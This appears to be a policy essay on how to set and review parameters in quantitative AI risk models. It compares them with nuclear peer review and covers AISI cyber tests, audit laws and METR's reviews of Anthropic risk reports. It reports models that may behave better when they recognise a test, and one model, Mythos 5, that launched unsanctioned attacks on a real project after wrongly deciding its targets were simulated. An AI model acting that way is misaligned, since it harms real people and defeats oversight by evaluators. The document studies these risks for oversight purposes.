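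Pooling results across model versions can give a misleading success rate. On Zero Energy, a still newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also made 12 attempts and failed each time, the pooled success rate would be 50%, which describes neither model. Engadget also reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated, which is the closest thing to a published version of the sixth rule.

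The rule also covers changes to the environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI (2026) describes extensive work since July on security, sandboxing and monitoring. The rate of 9 affected runs in 43 would therefore be a poor prior for an AISI evaluation today, even an evaluation of Mythos 5.

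If every change made old data unusable, modellers would never have long enough records and would always have to ask experts. DA-D8 restricts the use of old data without banning it, and AI modellers can do the same by giving results from the previous version a reduced weight, fixed in advance. They can also repeat a small set of tests on each new version. In 20 runs, four or more would be affected only 3% of the time if the true rate were still 6.3%, but 88% of the time if it were 29.2%. Repeating a test can be cheap once it exists. The median Zero Energy run by the newest model cost $168, or about $2,000 for 12 runs, although AISI spent five months building the range.

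### Adaptive attackers

Attackers may change their methods even if nobody changes the AI system. Suppose a developer records 1,000 attempts to get around its safeguards, of which 10 succeed. Someone then publishes a better technique, and 50 of the next 100 attempts succeed. The success rate across all 1,100 attempts is 5.5%, but the next attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding.

The analyst can treat a newly published technique as a change that triggers the sixth rule, and can estimate the success of the best known attack instead of the average attempt. The estimate still omits undiscovered attacks. Tests of attack ability have a similar limit. AISI said that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could have improved the Zero Energy results. Analysts should therefore label those results in a risk model as closer to a lower bound than a best estimate.

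### Systems that recognise tests

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. AISI called this the main limitation of its September comparison, since GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs that its environment was simulated. The same doubt applies to apparent improvements. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped newer models, while AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised an evaluation.

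Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes the situation is real. Only 40 of 100 test runs are then informative about the 5% rate, and all 100 would be clean 13% of the time. An analyst who treated every run as informative would calculate 0.6% and overstate the evidence against a 5% rate. To avoid this, the analyst would need to know which tests the model recognised, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal that.

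Bad behaviour in a test the model recognises is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

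Following their advice under the draft rules means counting every bad run in full and giving less weight to clean runs that the model may have recognised as tests. This biases the estimate upwards, which is reasonable for a cautious upper figure, but the result should not go into the risk model as a best estimate.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

None of the rules can produce data on an event that has not occurred. If a type of catastrophe occurred at a constant rate, three years without one would rule out, at the 95% level, only rates above about one a year. To rule out a probability above 1 in a million per task, a developer would need about 3 million relevant tasks without a failure.

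AI modellers can still collect data on the steps they can observe, but one well-documented near miss adds little. In AISI's July tests, human reviewers stopped the one malicious code change that reached them. With a Jeffreys prior, one success in one attempt gives an estimated 25% probability that reviewers would miss the next malicious change.

Strict rules for the measurable steps might mislead by making the whole model look well supported. If two steps are known to within 10% and a third only to within a factor of 1,000, the total is uncertain by roughly a factor of 1,000. The analyst can avoid inventing a value for the third step by working backwards from a limit. Suppose there are 200 serious attempts a year, tests show that 10% get past the safeguards, and a regulator tolerates one catastrophe in 1,000 years. The remaining step must then have a probability below 1 in 20,000. Showing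 that by testing would take about 60,000 trials without a failure, so a developer with 500 clean trials would have to find another argument or add another safeguard.

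## Who could review AI risk parameters

The draft rules would achieve little if only developers judged whether they had followed them. In the nuclear industry, outsiders judge this in a peer review, which depends on five things. The table compares these five things with what existed for AI in October 2026.

| Nuclear peer review depends on | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| A consensus standard to review against | None found for risk-model parameters |
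| A pool of qualified outsiders | A few organisations, with no agreed qualifications |
| Access to raw records | Partial, on terms that the developer largely sets |
| Written findings tied to a requirement | A few published reviews, graded on the reviewer's own scale |
| A regulator that relies on the result | No U.S. regulator that bases approvals on such a review |

The lack of a regulator also gives AI companies less reason to seek a review. A plant operator accepts peer review because it shortens the NRC's own examination of a request, but an AI company generally needs no licence that a good review could speed up. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory testing and auditing, with power to block or reverse the release of unsafe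 models.

### What the audit laws cover

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Illinois General Assembly passed as SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as very similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act except for the audits.

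The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law that covers frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for this check, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

The developer's framework determines whether the auditor would see a risk model's parameters. An auditor can complete the audit without seeing any probabilities if the framework requires only capability tests. But the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if a framework commits the developer to estimating probabilities and documenting each prior, the auditor has to check that the developer did so. A developer could therefore bring the draft rules within the audit by writing them into its framework. The auditor would still judge only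 whether the developer followed its procedure, not whether the procedure was good.

Illinois also lets developers comply by following a federal law, if the state designates one as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. Such an audit is closer to a review of parameters than the compliance audit in Illinois's own law.

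California enacted two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. From 2029, the first law allows only auditors on a state register to conduct "covered AI audits" (text reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor would see policies for setting parameters, and perhaps some parameters as evidence that staff follow the policies, but has no duty to judge the parameter values.

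AB 1405 requires auditors to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. Anyone relying on a risk model would then know if the auditor had accepted a failure count without seeing the test transcripts behind it.

The other law, SB 813, provides for something closer to a nuclear peer reviewer. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California must develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying metrics and methods for assessing them. Such an organisation could well examine parameters, but the law gives it no right to see them, so its access would depend on its contract with the developer.

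The version of SB 813 before the Assembly committee in July would have created a state commission to write safety standards. The commission's advanced standards had to include criteria for whether a system's level of risk was appropriate, given the severity and likelihood of potential harms. A reviewer could hardly have applied those criteria without an estimate of likelihood. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed the commission. It also shows that an even earlier draft gave developers an incentive by having courts presume that those with certified models had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but isn't conclusive.

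### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls could confirm that a company has a process for estimating risk without examining the estimates. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so access to parameters would depend on what each company agrees with its auditor.

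Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Embedded evaluators are well placed to see raw transcripts and early versions of an estimate, which a visiting auditor might miss. But a promise to embed evaluators doesn't guarantee them access to a risk model, and a company without a quantitative model has no parameters for them to review.

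Anthropic's proposal for regulation, published in June, is more specific about access. As the Assembly committee quotes it, evaluators would get an unredacted copy of the developer's latest risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and could question the developer. They would publish a review of the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and say whether they disagreed with its risk estimate. They would see any parameters in the report, but the proposal doesn't require the report to contain any.

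### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already reviewed several Anthropic risk reports. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also saw an unredacted version of the February 2026 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with that report mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the tests meant to detect a model that would misbehave.

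A test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous AI models it detects, would be an important parameter in a quantitative risk model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the test never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 1.1% if the test detects 90% of dangerous models, but only to 7.2% if it detects 30%.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) deals with another part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results of internal monitoring. Among other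 things, it objected that:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer.
- Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose first answers implied a higher risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.
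- The survey's title and wording could have encouraged employees to understate what the model could do.
- AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, and Anthropic's argument ignored this possibility.

The follow-up was one-sided, a flaw that DA-D7 is meant to prevent in common-cause data. Before the follow-up, 5 of 16 answers (31%) were above the lowest category. Afterwards, none were, apart from the one unclear answer. Nobody asked the other 11 employees whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction.

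METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't judge for itself how much pressure the employees had felt. It also lacked the expertise to investigate Anthropic's assumption that AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, such as biology. It did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research, not on the survey. METR grades an issue as "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the key conclusion, so none of these objections was critical. In a nuclear review, the grade depends on whether the analysis meets the requirement, even if the reviewer thinks the final number is about right. The nuclear approach is better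 for parameters, because a weak method that happens to give the right answer for one model may fail on the next.

In a nuclear closure review, the assessors wait for the correction and then check it. METR instead wrote a second version of its review that dropped two issues, including the miscounted answer, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR (2026) published both versions and promised another if the revised report differed in a way that mattered.

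Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it made no redactions. The veto was less dangerous because METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Outside review is also still optional. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

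### A review of one parameter

A review of a single parameter could be much smaller than these. Suppose a developer's risk model uses the pooled estimate for all seven models in AISI's July tests, 3.7% per run, as the probability that Mythos 5 takes an unsanctioned action on the live internet. The developer gives the reviewer:

- the definition of the event and the boundary of the AI system
- transcripts of all 122 runs, with the rules for classifying them
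- the prior, the reasons for it and the date on which the experts set it
- the calculation, in a form that the reviewer can rerun
- a list of changes since the tests to the model, its safeguards and the test conditions

The reviewer then checks whether the numerator and denominator are in the same unit, whether the seven models belong together, whether the analyst tested the prior before updating it, and whether the data still apply. The reviewer also classifies the runs without seeing the analyst's labels.

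With so few runs, reviewing only a sample isn't enough. The analyst counted 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs as clean. If three of those were affected, a reviewer who read ten of the 34 at random would have a 34% chance of missing all three. Counting them as affected would raise the estimate for Mythos 5 under a Jeffreys prior from 21.6% to 28.4%.

The finding could look like this. The four other parameters are invented.

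| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Draft rule 5: test the prior against the data before updating |
| Defect | The prior gave ten or more affected runs a probability of 0.00037, and the analyst updated it anyway. Nine of the ten affected runs came from Mythos 5. |
| Effect | A separate estimate for Mythos 5 is 21.6%, nearly six times the value in the risk model. |
| Extent | The analyst pooled the same seven models for four other parameters. |
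| Proposed resolution | Estimate Mythos 5 separately, and justify or undo the pooling for the other four. |
| Condition for closing | Someone who did not make the correction repeats the calculation, confirms that the risk model uses the new value, and checks the other four parameters. |

If the developer withholds the transcripts, the reviewer can't confirm the count and should report that as a finding. For a parameter based only on expert judgement, the reviewer would ask for the exact questions, the answer options and every expert's first and final answers. METR found its main problems with the survey in this kind of material.

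### Confidentiality, expertise and speed

Developers have good reasons to keep some parameters secret. A table of success probabilities for each step of a cyberattack would show attackers which step most needs work. But a reviewer can examine the values without publishing them. Under the Illinois law, developers may require auditors to read documents on the premises and may restrict note-taking. A reviewer could also publish a finding that an estimate is about six times too low without giving the estimate.

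Secrecy makes it harder for a regulator to rely on the review. Under Illinois law, officials receive a redacted audit report, and the access they can request is also subject to redactions. The law exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, but it gives officials no clear right to demand one.

The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. METR's reviewers acknowledged gaps in their own expertise, and SaferAI could recruit only about a fifth of the cybersecurity specialists it approached. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the Illinois law requires. Nuclear operators fill review teams partly with engineers from other plants. AI companies compete more directly, and an engineer reviewing a rival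 would see valuable secrets. SB 813 brings engineers from competing companies into the state's working groups, but only to advise on standards and criteria.

When the pool of reviewers is small, strict independence rules also make it harder to find one. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as the audit ends.

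Splitting the review would help, because a data analyst from the nuclear industry could check units, priors and conflict tests without knowing much about AI, while the reviewer who classifies transcripts and judges whether a test resembles real use needs to know the field.

AI developers also build new models faster than reviewers can assess them. METR began its formal review of the research-automation section on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final versions to Anthropic on 27 April, 52 days later. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. An annual audit could be several models out of date.

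The nuclear distinction between upgrades and maintenance offers a partial solution. Reviewers could approve a developer's definitions, counting rules and method for setting priors once, then let the developer add results from new models without another full review. But if the test and method stayed the same, adding even the nearly fivefold rise in out-of-scope attacks from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would count as maintenance. Reviewers would also need a rule requiring a new review after large changes, such as when an important parameter more than doubles.

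The reviewers would already have approved the definitions and the prior, so the new review could focus on the transcripts. Reviewing 43 transcripts at half an hour each would take one person about three working days.
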